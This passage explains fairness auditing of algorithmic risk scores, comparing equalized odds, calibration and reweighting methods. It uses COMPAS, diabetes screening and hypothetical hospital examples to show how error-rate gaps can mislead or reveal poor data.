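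The institution must also decide how much each outcome matters. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite surveys that asked Americans how programs that allocate benefits by algorithm should balance competing goals. Surveys can inform the decision, but people will still disagree, and the majority may give little weight to a small group's needs. The law also limits the institution's options, since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions forbids colleges from making race-based decisions, such as giving extra value to applicants of one race.

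A policy chosen by its outcomes may also be harder for outsiders to check. An auditor can compare two error rates with a published tolerance, but challenging this kind of policy requires examining the hospital's estimates and weights, which few hospitals publish. Even so, choosing by outcomes is the better way to design a policy if the hospital can estimate those outcomes and will explain its weights. The error rates are still worth publishing because they can reveal mistakes in the estimates.

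### A gap as a reason to investigate

A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk scores to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed. The hospital in the first example would violate a similar law for hospitals, even though it knew every patient's risk exactly. A better rule would require the hospital to investigate and explain the gap in error rates.

The reason to investigate a gap between groups is that the score may have poor data on one group or work badly for it. Hardt and colleagues hoped that equalized odds would encourage designers to collect better information about that group. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a gap in false positive rates is weak evidence of poor information. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had a higher false positive rate than white defendants, but a model of violent rearrest ranked them by risk slightly more accurately (an AUROC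 of 0.76, against 0.75 for white defendants).

The researchers then discarded information about Black defendants. The false positive rate for this group fell, matching the rate for white defendants when the AUROC was only 0.57, barely better than guessing. Discarding the information also meant flagging fewer of the Black defendants who would reoffend, but the change would have looked like progress to someone who checked only false positive rates. Counterfactual equalized odds covers both kinds of error, so an audit based on it would be more likely to detect this harm.

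Checking only calibration can also miss problems. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the measurements of age and body mass index less accurate for Asian patients. The model's estimates moved toward the average, which put 97% of Asian patients above the screening threshold instead of 81%. The model was still calibrated, but it sent many more people for tests they didn't need. Comparing false positive rates would have shown that something had changed.

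To interpret a gap, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting one group so that its mix of characteristics matches the other's. In the first example, this means counting each high-risk patient in group B 2.5 times and each low-risk patient 0.625 times, so that both groups have 500 of each. Group B's rates then become 86% and 31%, the same as group A's, so the whole gap came from the different mixes of risk.

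Suppose instead that doctors record fewer symptoms for group B, so that its "low-risk" patients actually have a 20% chance of coming to harm. After the same reweighting, the hospital treats only 75% of the group B patients who need treatment, compared with 86% in group A. The remaining 11-point gap is a sign that the same score corresponds to different risks in the two groups, and the hospital should look for the unrecorded symptoms before it considers changing any thresholds.

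Reweighting can't prove that a gap is harmless. Pfohl and colleagues warn that both ordinary and reweighted comparisons can mislead when the data are a skewed sample of the population. Untreated patients are such a sample whenever doctors treat the sickest patients first, so an auditor still needs the methods and assumptions described earlier to estimate counterfactual error rates. The groups may also differ in their mix of risk because of an injustice that the hospital could help correct, for example by offering preventive care to the higher-risk group.

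A hospital may be able to narrow even a harmless gap by learning more about its patients. Suppose a new test shows that half of the patients at 60% risk in each group are really at 90% and the other half at 30%, and the hospital treats only those at 90%. The gap in true positive rates falls from 26 points to 19, and the gap in false positive rates from 21 points to 3. The hospital treats fewer patients in need (315 instead of 420), but it gives half as many treatments, and the net benefit doubles from 70 to 140. Equalizing the old score's error rates would have reduced the net benefit to about 10.
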